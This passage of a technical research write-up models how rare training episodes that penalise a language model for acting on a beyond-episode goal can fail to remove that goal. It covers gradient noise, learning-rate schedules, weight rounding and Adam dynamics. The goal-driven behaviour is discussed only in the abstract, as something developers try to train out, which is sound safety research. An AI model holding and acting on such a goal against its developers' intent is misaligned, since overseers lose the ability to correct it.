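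The noise floor is the trigger frequency at which the expected change over the run equals the random change. Using the exact solution for θ from the previous section, an expected change of −0.32 requires f to be about 3/10,000, or some 3,100 conflicts in the run. So of the three frequencies considered earlier, 1/100 and 1/1,000 lie above the floor and 1/10,000 lies below it. The floor depends heavily on σ:

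| Background noise σ | Random change in θ from the background | Noise floor | Conflicts in the run at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 in 570 | 17,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 in 3,200 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 1 in 28,000 | 350 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 1 in 250,000 | 39 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1.2 million | 8 |

In the middle of the table, the floor is roughly proportional to σ. The noise is very large at σ = 1, where one standard deviation moves the act rate from 90% to either 28% or 99.5%. The floor there is lower than proportionality would suggest, because a downward push that large takes the act rate through 50%, where the penalty works best. At the bottom of the table, the only noise left comes from the conflicts themselves.

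A higher learning rate does not help a run below the floor. On the average path, η = 100 lowered the act rate to 0.013 in the run with f = 1/10,000. But with σ = 0.1, the same learning rate produces a random change of about 32 log-odds units, so the act rate would end up very close to 0 or very close to 1, largely by chance.

A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee that θ changes enough to matter either. With η = 0.01 and f = 1/1,000, the push is still almost three times the noise, but θ moves by only about 0.01. The ratio measures how reliable the direction of the change is, so one also has to check its size.

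Noise also does not protect the goal. Random changes are as likely to lower θ as to raise it, and across many runs with f = 1/10,000 the average change is still about −0.09. But below the floor, a developer has no assurance that the penalty had its intended effect in the one run that produced the model.

### The gradient noise scale

The value σ = 0.1 is illustrative, but researchers have measured a closely related quantity. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, wanted to predict the largest batch worth using. They defined a "gradient noise scale," which in its simple form is:

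B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The numerator tr(Σ) adds up the variances of all the gradient's components for a single example, and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so the squared error of the batch gradient, relative to |G|², is B_simple/B on average. When B equals the noise scale, the error is as large as the gradient itself. A version of the measure that also accounts for the curvature of the loss gives the progress from one well-chosen step:

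progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of the maximum, and much larger batches mostly waste computation.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction by training models at many batch sizes and finding where larger batches began to give diminishing returns. The simple noise scale matched these batch sizes to within about an order of magnitude. They ranged from 20 images for a small image-compressing network to over 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 images during the main phase of training.

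The noise scale is the inverse square of a per-example signal-to-noise ratio. For the single direction that controls the behavior, with only background noise, it is σ²/(f·m)², the second term in the formula for n. The noise scale of that direction is therefore the number of episodes needed to distinguish a rare conflict from background noise, about 123 million in the example with f = 1/10,000.

### Measurements in reinforcement learning

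The most detailed recent measurements come from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models that uses a group average as its baseline. The noise measurements used small two-layer networks on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the network swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed runner move forward. At saved checkpoints, the researchers estimated the true policy gradient from about two million episodes, then measured how far 128 separate batches of 65,536 episodes varied. They repeated this for episodes of three lengths. The noise scales, in episodes, were:

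| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

Longer episodes were noisier, and the more complex task was 4 to 11 times noisier at every length. The increase with length fits a bound that Wei and colleagues derive. If the reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, because a single reward multiplies the gradient of every action. The noise scale also depended on the baseline. At the starting policy for the five-action pendulum, it was about 10 with the group average as baseline and about 70,000 with no baseline.

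Wei and colleagues also trained language models, but they measured noise scales only in the control tasks, so their language model results are indirect evidence. PPO performed better at small batch sizes, where its separate network for estimating the baseline reduces noise. GRPO matched or outperformed PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 on math problems, and matched it at 2,048 on longer tasks in a computer terminal, though the terminal comparison rests on one training run per setting.

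The noise scale also tends to rise during training. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, tracked it over ten Atari games, with three runs of a Q-learning agent on each. It rose as the agents' behavior settled, which Park measured by how small a share of situations had a different preferred action after an update.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports signal-to-noise figures for a language model trained with GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. They range from −12.0 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, to −16.8 on the much harder BeyondAIME. These must be logarithms, because the underlying ratio, the squared average gradient divided by the variance, cannot be negative. If they are in decibels, the variance is 16 to 48 times the squared average. If they are natural logarithms, it is 160,000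 to 20 million times the squared average. The figures suggest that harder problems give noisier gradients, as McCandlish and colleagues expected, but they are a poor guide to the absolute amount of noise. They also describe gradients with respect to the model's intermediate outputs, not its weights.

### Why these figures do not give σ

None of these measurements can simply replace σ = 0.1 in the example, because the noise scale combines the variances in every direction in parameter space. The HalfCheetah network has 5,772 parameters. If its noise scale is 4,032, the variances in all directions add up to 4,032 when gradients are measured in units of the true gradient's length. That averages about 0.7 per direction, but the variance along any particular direction could be anywhere from zero to 4,032. McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of a gradient can have very different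 noise scales. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, defines one signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter and a separate one for the pooled gradient.

The noise scale is also a ratio, so it can change without any change in the noise. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to grow during training mainly because the true gradient shrinks. In the pendulum task, however, going from 25 to 200 actions raised the squared length of the true gradient more than fivefold. The noise scale rose by only about a fifth, from 447 to 533, so the variance must have risen about sixfold. A developer who used the noise scale as a proxy for σ would have missed nearly all of that increase.

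Measuring σ directly should be feasible for a known kind of conflict. If g_i is the gradient from ordinary episode i and ∇θ is the gradient of the log-odds, as before, then σ is the standard deviation over episodes of:

(∇θ · g_i) / ‖∇θ‖²

This takes one dot product per episode. The result depends on how many parameters the model's behavior in conflicts shares with its behavior elsewhere. σ could be large if the parameters that determine whether the model writes the impassioned letter also control the tone of every answer. If ordinary tasks barely affect those parameters, σ could be close to zero, and a few hundred conflicts or fewer might be enough for the signal to exceed the noise.

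### Dependent and heavy-tailed noise

The √T rule assumes that noise is independent from one step to the next. This is doubtful in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues note in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) that the data in value-based methods such as Q-learning are not independent and identically distributed, because the policy that collects them keeps changing. Park argues that these shifts are most severe early in training.

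Fresh sampling removes part of the problem. If every batch is new, its error relative to the expected gradient at the current parameters is uncorrelated with earlier errors, however the model reached those parameters. Methods that reuse old episodes lose this guarantee. Even with fresh batches, the expected background gradient along θ may not be exactly zero, and it may change slowly. For example, if training is gradually making the model's responses longer, hundreds of consecutive batches might push θ the same way.

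If each step's noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous step's, and the correlation decays geometrically, the variance over a long run is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times larger than it would be with independent noise. The random change in the example rises from 0.32 to about 1.4, and the noise floor rises from about 3/10,000 to about 10/10,000.

Some kinds of dependence reduce noise instead. When a developer goes through a fixed data set without repeats, the errors from the choice of examples cancel over a full pass. In reinforcement learning, this reduces only the noise from the choice of tasks, since the model samples new answers each time.

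Grouping creates a different kind of dependence because attempts in a GRPO group share a baseline. Wei and colleagues therefore treat whole groups as the independent units. With groups of 16, a run with 1,000 conflict episodes contains about 63 different conflicts. If conflicts vary a lot from task to task, the effective sample size is closer to 63 than to 1,000.

The rule also holds only if the noise has finite variance. If extreme gradients are common enough that the variance is infinite, a few of them dominate the sum and the noise grows faster than √T. For example, if the probability of a gradient larger than x falls as x^(−1.5), the noise grows as T^(2/3). Over 10,000 steps the signal-to-noise ratio then improves by a factor of about 22 instead of 100, and the number of episodes needed grows as 1/f³ instead of 1/f².

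Infinite variance is unlikely in language model training. Wei and colleagues point out that rewards, advantages and response lengths are bounded in their language tasks, so the moments they need are finite. Most training also clips very large gradients. But a small share of episodes can still contribute most of the variance, and the normal approximation may then be poor even over a long run.

### Runs with only a few conflicts

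The conflicts' own noise is a clear example of this. The last row of the table, with no background noise, has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 at an average of eight conflicts. With q = 0.9, such a run contains an average of 0.8 cases of declining. About 45% of these runs contain none, so they miss the source of nine-tenths of the expected push. The other 55% get one or more sudden jumps. A mean and standard deviation describe this distribution badly, and the earlier 38% figure does not apply here because it relied on a normal distribution. With η = 1 and batches of 1,000, each case of declining moves θ by only about −0.0008.

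Having few successes also affects what the model learns. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) argues that GRPO updates are noisy when successes are rare, because the successful answers' contribution comes from very few samples, often just one. In a conflict, a success is an answer in which the model declines to act on its goal. If there is only one, the update makes everything about that answer more likely, including its phrasing, its length and its approach to the problem. Over a thousand such answers, these accidental features would mostly average out and leave the decision to decline. The one-parameter model leaves out these differences between answers, so it overstates how much a model can learn from one or two.

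Developers face a similar limit when they estimate how common conflicts are. If they read 10,000 randomly chosen episodes and find no conflict, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/10,000. In the example with σ = 0.1, that bound is almost exactly the noise floor, so even an audit this large could not rule out conflicts common enough to influence training.

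## Learning-rate schedules and finite training length

A finite training run can fail to remove the behavior in four ways. Random changes to θ may outweigh the penalty's effect, as happens below the noise floor. The updates may be so small in total that θ hardly moves even on the average path. The run may never sample a conflict. Or the computer may round the updates away because it stores each weight with too few digits.

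A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, raising the learning rate increases the total parameter movement and can lift updates above the rounding threshold. But it cannot produce a signal from a conflict that the run never sampled, and it may amplify the background noise as much as the signal.

### The chance of never sampling a conflict

As before, the chance that n episodes contain no conflict is about e^(−fn). For the example run of ten million episodes, this is 37% if f is one in ten million, 0.005% if f is one in a million, and practically zero if f is one in 10,000. A single kind of conflict therefore has to be rarer than any of the noise floors computed so far before the chance of never encountering it matters.

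A run of a given length is more likely to contain no conflicts when developers reuse tasks. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on about 13,000 problems. If one in 10,000 of the problems a developer might have collected contains a conflict, a set of 13,000 has a 27% chance of containing none, and going through the set ten times doesn't change that chance. Here n is the number of distinct problems, not the number of episodes. The trigger frequency in the actual run is either zero or at least 1/13,000, whatever it was in the population the problems came from.

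Finite training length also matters when there are many kinds of conflict. If there are a thousand kinds and each occurs in one episode in ten million, their total frequency is 1/10,000. A run of ten million episodes then contains about 1,000 conflicts, but about 370 of the kinds never occur. Penalties for the other 630 reduce the penalized behavior in those 370 only if the model generalizes across kinds.

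### The learning-rate budget

The earlier calculations kept the effective step size η constant. If it changes over time, the same derivation gives:

G(θ at the end) = G(θ at the start) − f·c·Ση

The learning-rate budget, Ση, is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, and it limits how far the penalty can move the model on the average path. For example, lowering the act rate from 90% to 50% requires G to fall by 13.3, so with c = 1 and f = 1/1,000 the budget must be about 13,300. The order of large and small steps doesn't matter as long as f stays constant.

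If η falls linearly from 1 to zero over 10,000 steps, its average is one half, so the budget is 5,000 instead of 10,000. With f = 1/1,000, G is then 8.283 instead of 13.283, which gives θ = 1.646 and a final act rate of 0.84, compared with 0.69 at a constant η. With f = 1/100, the final act rate is 0.032 instead of 0.013.

The schedule also affects the noise. The expected change in θ is proportional to Ση, but the variances of independent random changes add, so the noise is proportional to √(Ση²). As long as q does not move much, the signal-to-noise ratio is:

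SNR = (f·m·√B / σ) · Ση / √(Ση²)

Here m is the average gradient within a conflict, c·q(1 − q), and B is the batch size. At a constant rate the last factor is √T. Its square is therefore the number of constant-rate steps that would give the same ratio, or the effective number of steps:

effective steps = (Ση)² / Ση²

For linear decay to zero, η averages 1/2 of its peak and η² averages 1/3 of the peak squared, so the effective number is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4 of T. Cosine decay follows half a cosine wave from the peak down to zero. Its η also averages 1/2 of the peak, but η² averages 3/8 of the peak squared, so the effective number is (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 of T.

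If the learning rate at step t is η = 1/t, the sum of the rates grows as the logarithm of T, while the sum of their squares never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The effective number of steps therefore grows only as the square of the logarithm of T, and is 58 for a run of 10,000 steps. A 1/t run would need roughly e^10,000 steps to match the budget of the constant-rate run.

The table gives results for the running example, with a peak η of 1, c = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last two columns give the final act rate (for f = 1/1,000 and a starting rate of 0.9) and the noise floor.

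| Schedule over 10,000 steps | Budget | Effective steps | Final q | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last 20% | 9,000 | 9,350 | 0.73 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Cosine to 10% of the peak | 5,500 | 7,490 | 0.83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Linear to zero | 5,000 | 7,500 | 0.84 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Cosine to zero | 5,000 | 6,670 | 0.84 | 1 in 2,500 |
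| 1/t | 9.8 | 58 | 0.90 | 1 in 220 |

Except for 1/t, these schedules mainly change the budget and barely change the noise floor. Switching from a constant rate to linear decay with the same peak roughly halves the penalty's effect, but a developer can still detect it almost as reliably.

### Schedules in recent training

For years, pretraining runs usually used a short warmup followed by cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, compared this with other schedules on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that linear decay to zero consistently did better. In one comparison, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with linear decay to 10%. If both runs had the same peak rate, the run with the lower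 loss had 36% of the other's learning-rate budget. So a schedule can improve the average loss and reduce computation while leaving much less learning-rate budget for correcting rare behavior.

Several technical reports from 2026 describe a different schedule, warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. NVIDIA used it for two large models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of 25 trillion tokens in which the rate decays to 1% of its peak over the last 5 trillion. At 25 million tokens per batch, the run takes about a million steps, and its budget is about 86% of what a constant rate would give. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run of 20 trillion tokens, also with decay over the last 5 trillion, and its budget is about 83% of the constant-rate budget. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for most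 of 7.1 trillion tokens and a minimum of one-tenth of the peak.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing this schedule. A cosine schedule fixes the stopping point in advance, so extending the run changes the whole curve, and any checkpoint saved before the end has already gone through part of the decay. In the report's test at 100,000 steps, a decay of 20,000 steps also gave a lower loss than cosine. Some researchers omit the decay altogether. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) studies a constant rate after warmup in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

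These are pretraining schedules, but most of the conflicts described so far would arise in reinforcement learning, where a constant rate is common. Zhang and colleagues describe a constant 10⁻⁶ as the default. They argue that a preset decay schedule suits reinforcement learning poorly because nobody knows in advance how long a run should last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a constant rate with a short warmup for the same reason, and adds that the rate is already so low that decaying it would make the updates negligible.

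A constant rate doesn't guarantee a large budget, since the run may collapse first. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters at 10⁻⁶, its accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. To prevent this, they started lowering the rate soon after the model's responses suddenly became longer, halving it at regular intervals until it reached one-tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the decay began at step 204. If the rate halves every 204 steps, a run of 1,000 steps has about 40% of the constant-rate budget. That is less than under linear decay, but the run may avoid collapsing before it ends.

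Peak learning rates in reinforcement learning are hundreds of times lower than in pretraining, but one experiment suggests that η can still be far above 1 for some behaviors. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised a model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84. If accuracy were the probability of a single behavior, this would be a change of 3.2 log-odds units, which would require an η of about 23 in the one-parameter model. This figure does not carry over to rare conflicts, because every batch contained these puzzles and the optimizer rescaled the gradient.

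### Updates lost to rounding

The accuracy jump in that experiment occurred in a copy of the model with 32-bit weights. In a copy that used ordinary rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, accuracy stayed at 0.19 over three successive updates. Bfloat16 keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so neighboring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart. If a weight starts on one of these values and an update moves it by less than roughly |w|/256, the weight rounds back to its original value.

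Language model developers mostly use the Adam optimizer, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, so one update typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated that at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, such an update is too small to change bfloat16 weights much larger than 0.0008. About 95% to 98% of the weights in the five models they examined were above that size. When they trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change from one step to the next, although about 99% of the gradients were not zero.

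The effect is also visible over whole training runs. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. They reject an earlier explanation by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that the unchanged weights had zero gradients. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, as one would expect if rounding had been hiding small updates. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the changes also occur in much the same regions of the network across different data sets and training methods.

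How much this protects a beyond-episode goal depends on which copy of the weights the optimizer updates. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that the lost updates are permanently lost if the only copy is in bfloat16 and the program always rounds to the nearest value. A rare conflict's gradient only shifts the average for the whole batch. If the batch's update is far below the rounding threshold with or without that shift, the shift has no effect. If background noise sometimes carries the weight across a rounding boundary, the shift slightly changes how often this happens, so it keeps part of its effect.

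Rounding also undermines the earlier argument that batch size does not affect the average push. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes that when the main copy of the weights is in bfloat16, many small updates no longer add up to one large one. Stochastic rounding avoids the problem by choosing randomly between the two neighboring values, with probabilities that make the average equal the unrounded value. An update one-hundredth the size of the gap between those values then has a one-in-a-hundred chance of moving the weight by the full gap.

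Most reinforcement learning systems keep the main copy of the weights in 32 bits and round it to bfloat16 only to run the model. Small updates therefore accumulate in the main copy until they cross a rounding boundary and change the bfloat16 value. In Miahi and Belilovsky's example, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 consistent steps to do so. Gao and Gao estimate that the rounded copy, which generates the training episodes, lags behind the main copy by 50 to 150 steps. That lag is short in a run of 10,000 steps but could take up all of a 150-step run.

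If the learning rate decays, a delayed change may never appear in the rounded copy. Suppose the rate falls linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to zero over 10,000 steps. The rates in the last 510 steps add up to about 0.00004, which is the distance to the nearest boundary for a weight of 0.01 in the middle of its rounding interval. A weight in that position when those steps begin will not change in the rounded copy, even if every remaining update points the same way. Weights already near a boundary can still cross it. If the developer releases the rounded copy, it will lack any part of the penalty's effect that has not moved a weight across a boundary by the end of training.

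Gao and Gao's remedy replaces ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, or a similar rule that carries the rounding error forward, and computes the loss on the rounded copy. It beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs and lost by more than one point in one pair. Training collapsed in several runs that used the new rounding rule without computing the loss on the rounded copy.

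### A pull toward a fixed value

All of these calculations assume that only the penalty and chance move θ. Other parts of training may pull it back, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ordinary tasks can also pull on θ if the model performs them best at a particular value of some parameter that θ depends on.

To model this, add a term (h/2)(θ − θ₀)² to the loss, where θ₀ is the value that the pull favors and h is its strength. Write s for the mean gradient from the penalty, f·c·q(1 − q). The average change in one step is then:

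E[Δθ] = −η(s + h(θ − θ₀))

This is zero when θ is s/h below θ₀. The penalty therefore shifts θ by s/h and no further, however long training lasts. The learning rate affects only how quickly θ gets there.

Random changes keep θ moving around that point. Let D be its distance from the resting point. Each step multiplies D by 1 − ηh and adds a random amount with variance η²σ²/B. Once the variance V of D has settled, it has to satisfy:

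V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B

For small ηh, the square is about 1 − 2ηh, so 2ηhV = η²σ²/B. The standard deviation of θ is the square root of V:

fluctuation = √(ησ² / (2Bh))

This treatment comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They approximate constant-rate gradient descent by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a force pulls a randomly moving quantity back toward a center. Their multi-parameter equation reduces to the formula above when there is only one parameter. The equation requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, so it does not apply when h = 0. In such a flat direction, no force pulls θ back, and its variance keeps growing for as long as training continues.

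Dividing the shift by the fluctuation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (s/σ) · √(2B / (ηh))

In a flat direction, the ratio at a constant learning rate is (s/σ)·√(BT), which does not depend on η. The pull replaces the run length T with 2/(ηh), because it gradually erases the effects of old updates, so θ reflects only a recent stretch of training. A lower learning rate lengthens that stretch and averages out more noise. Cutting η to a quarter halves the fluctuation, and therefore the noise floor, as long as the run still lasts several multiples of 1/(ηh) steps. If the run is shorter than that, the direction is in effect flat, and lowering η further helps little.

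For example, suppose f = 1/1,000, h = 0.001, and the pull favors the starting act rate of 90%. With η = 1, the shift is about 0.09 and the fluctuation is 0.07, so the ratio is 1.3. With η = 0.25, the fluctuation is 0.035, and the ratio after 10,000 steps is about 2.3. The penalty's effect is much more reliable at the lower learning rate, but the act rate still settles at about 89%. In a flat direction, the same penalty would lower it to 69% at η = 1, and further in a longer run.

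Weight decay has a meaningful effect only at some stages of training. If the learning rate is α and the weight decay coefficient is λ, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction αλ, so they retain past updates for about 1/(αλ) steps. For Nemotron 3 Super, at its peak learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 0.1, this is about 22,000 steps, or 2% of the run. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and Gao, the learning rate was 10⁻⁶ and the weight decay 0.01, which gives 100 million steps. Most of those runs lasted only 150 steps, so weight decay had almost no effect in any direction.

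Many reinforcement learning methods also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model. If this penalty has strength β and measures the divergence between the two models' probabilities, the best θ is exactly c/β lower than the reference model's. This difference does not depend on f, because the loss of reward and the penalty for behavior in a conflict both apply only when a conflict arises. As conflicts become rarer, the average gradients from both weaken together, whereas weight decay acts at every step and comes to outweigh the reward gradient.

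A pull also changes which schedule is best. If η at step t is 1/(h·t), the final θ is an equally weighted average over all T steps, so the effective number of steps is T. In a flat direction, by contrast, the schedule η = 1/t had only 58 effective steps out of 10,000.

For the same reason, learning-rate decay can reveal a small shift that noise has hidden. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a test in which weight decay raised the effective rate, so the model learned faster but also accumulated more noise. The model with weight decay finished with a higher loss than the one without it when the learning rate decayed over only the last 10% of the run, but with a lower loss when the learning rate decayed over the last 30%, because the noise had more time to fade. This result concerns average loss, and the gradient presumably pulls the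 weights back along most of the directions that affect it. Along a flat direction, a period at a low rate would add little new noise but would not remove the old noise.

### Conflicts that first arise late in training

A conflict can affect the model only after it arises, so only the budget remaining at that point matters. A conflict might arise late because developers add tasks with several cooperating copies of the model late in training, or because the model forms a beyond-episode goal only after becoming fairly capable. In the second case, the tasks may have been the same all along, but the model previously had no such goal for them to conflict with.

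Suppose that conflicts with f = 1/100 first arise after 9,000 of the 10,000 steps. The last 1,000 steps contain about 10,000 of them. At a constant learning rate of η = 1, the remaining budget is 1,000, and the act rate falls from 90% to 69%. Under linear decay to zero, the learning rate has fallen to 0.1 by then and averages 0.05 over the remaining steps, so the remaining budget is 50 and the act rate ends at 89.6%. If the learning rate is constant and then decays linearly over the last 20% of steps, the remaining budget is 250 and the act rate ends at about 88%. Under linear decay throughout training, only a quarter of the total budget remains for a conflict that first arises halfway through.

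Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula for how much the update at step i contributes to the final weights:

c_i = α_i·λ·(1 − α_{i+1}·λ)·(1 − α_{i+2}·λ) ⋯ (1 − α_T·λ)

Here c_i is the weight on an update, not the penalty size c. Its first factor is the learning rate at that step, and the product is the share of the update that remains after later weight decay. As λ approaches zero, the product approaches 1 and c_i approaches the learning rate, so a conflict in a flat direction counts in proportion to the learning rate when it occurs. With substantial weight decay, conflicts very early in training also count for little. Later updates may also undo what the model learned from these early conflicts by means other than weight decay.

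One study tested how well the timing of data predicts what a model retains by training ten models of 610 million parameters, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop. The training loss kept falling steadily afterward, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed that the model was learning less from new kinds of data.

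The clearest evidence on late-arriving data comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a study with over 250 runs. In its main experiments, a model of 630 million parameters that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text trained on another 21 billion, including a fixed amount of mathematical text that arrived at different times in different runs. When the learning rate decayed throughout the continued training, spreading the mathematical text over a longer period gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. At a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was best.

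Two other studies found similar problems. According to *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), sorting data from worst to best conflicts with a decaying learning rate, because the best data arrives when the model can learn least from it. In a test reported in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This helped with warmup-stable-decay, but with cosine decay the model scored slightly lower than it did without the extra curated data. The developers conjecture that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule was too low for the model to adapt.

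In all of these experiments, the late data made up a large share of the batches and the models learned by predicting text. A rare conflict would contribute far less gradient, and in reinforcement learning its contribution would also depend on the act rate. The effect of the remaining budget should still apply to rare conflicts, because the budget multiplies f in the equation for G, whatever the value of f.

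Some training plans use very low learning rates at the end. One model in *Marco-MoE* (2026) had a peak rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ in the first of four stages. In the fourth, the rate fell from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to zero, averaging about 0.6% of the peak. If η were proportional to the learning rate, a conflict that first arose in the fourth stage would need more than 150 steps to get the same push as one step at the peak rate.

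Developers can avoid this when they control when the new data is added. In all 19 comparisons in the study of mathematical text, holding the learning rate high when the new data arrived and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps gave the best results. The same plan would work for multi-agent tasks that a developer adds at a known step. It is harder to apply to a long-term goal, because the developer may not know when the model acquires one.

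## Why a larger penalty does not replace a higher frequency

Suppose a developer finds a kind of conflict in only one episode in 10,000. Making it ten times more common means writing new training tasks, whereas making the penalty ten times larger may take one line of code. Under plain gradient descent, both changes have the same average effect, because the expected update, −η·f·c·q(1 − q), contains the trigger frequency f and the penalty size c only as a product. But few developers train language models with plain gradient descent, and most standard additions to it can weaken the effect of c much more than the effect of f.

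### The exchange under plain gradient descent

Two versions of the 10,000-step run both have q = 0.9. In the first, f = 1/1,000 and c = 0.1. In the second, conflicts are a tenth as common and the penalty is ten times larger, so f = 1/10,000 and c = 1. On average, θ moves by about −0.09 in both.

Making the penalty ten times larger and the conflicts ten times rarer increases the noise from the conflicts themselves. Their average squared gradient per episode is f·v, where v is the average squared gradient within a conflict and is proportional to c². The larger penalty multiplies v by 100 and the lower frequency divides f by 10, so f·v grows tenfold. The standard deviation that the conflicts add to θ over the run rises from 0.0026 to 0.0081. With σ = 0.1 this hardly matters, because the background contributes 0.32 in either case.

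The difference between a larger penalty and a higher frequency matters more when background noise is low. The push matches the noise after n = v/(f·m²) + σ²/(f²·m²) episodes, where m = c·q(1 − q). Since v and m² both grow as c², the penalty c cancels out of the first term, while the second falls as 1/c². A larger penalty can therefore overcome background noise, but it can't reduce the number of conflicts that the first term requires, which is about eight at q = 0.9. The earlier √f limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode also holds for any penalty. With f = 1/10,000 and σ = 0.1, the two terms are equal at c = 39, a penalty 39 times as large as the whole range of ordinary rewards. Up to roughly that point, a developer using plain gradient descent can substitute a larger penalty for a higher frequency.

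### Adam's response to a rare gradient

In Adam's update, M is the running average of a weight's gradient g, and V is a running average of g²:

M ← β₁·M + (1 − β₁)·g

V ← β₂·V + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − α·M / √V

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly past values lose weight in the averages. (The full algorithm also adds a tiny constant to the denominator and corrects the averages early in training.) β₁ is usually 0.9. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists a β₂ of 0.999 for the older language model BERT and 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

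Consider a weight that only conflicts affect, and suppose the last conflict was long enough ago that both averages are near zero. A new conflict contributes a gradient g. After k more steps without a conflict, M = (1 − β₁)·β₁^k·g and V = (1 − β₂)·β₂^k·g². In the ratio M/√V the size of g cancels, leaving only its sign, so the weight moves at that step by:

α · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · (β₁/√β₂)^k

These moves form a geometric series, which converges as long as β₁ is less than √β₂. Its sum is:

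total move = α · (1 − β₁) / [√(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁/√β₂)]

Under Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, one isolated conflict moves the weight by about 32 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, it moves the weight by about 6 times the learning rate. A penalty of 1% of the reward range moves the weight the same distance as a penalty of 100%. Batch size also cancels, so the other 999 episodes no longer dilute the conflict. Ten such conflicts, if they are far enough apart, move the weight ten times as far as one.

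The penalty's size does not cancel when the gradient is very small, because of the constant added to the denominator. Llama 2 was trained with a constant of 10⁻⁵, so with β₂ = 0.95 a lone gradient has to be well above 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the cancellation to hold. Below that, the update is again roughly proportional to the penalty. Averaging over a batch of 1,000 episodes divides a conflict's gradient by 1,000, so gradients this small could be common.

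Conflicts that recur within the optimizer's memory behave differently. V reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 1,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999 and 20 for β₂ = 0.95. Suppose a share p of batches contain a conflict, each with the same gradient g, and many of them fall within that window. V then settles near p·g², while M averages p·g, so the average move per step has size:

α · p·|g| / √(p·g²) = α·√p

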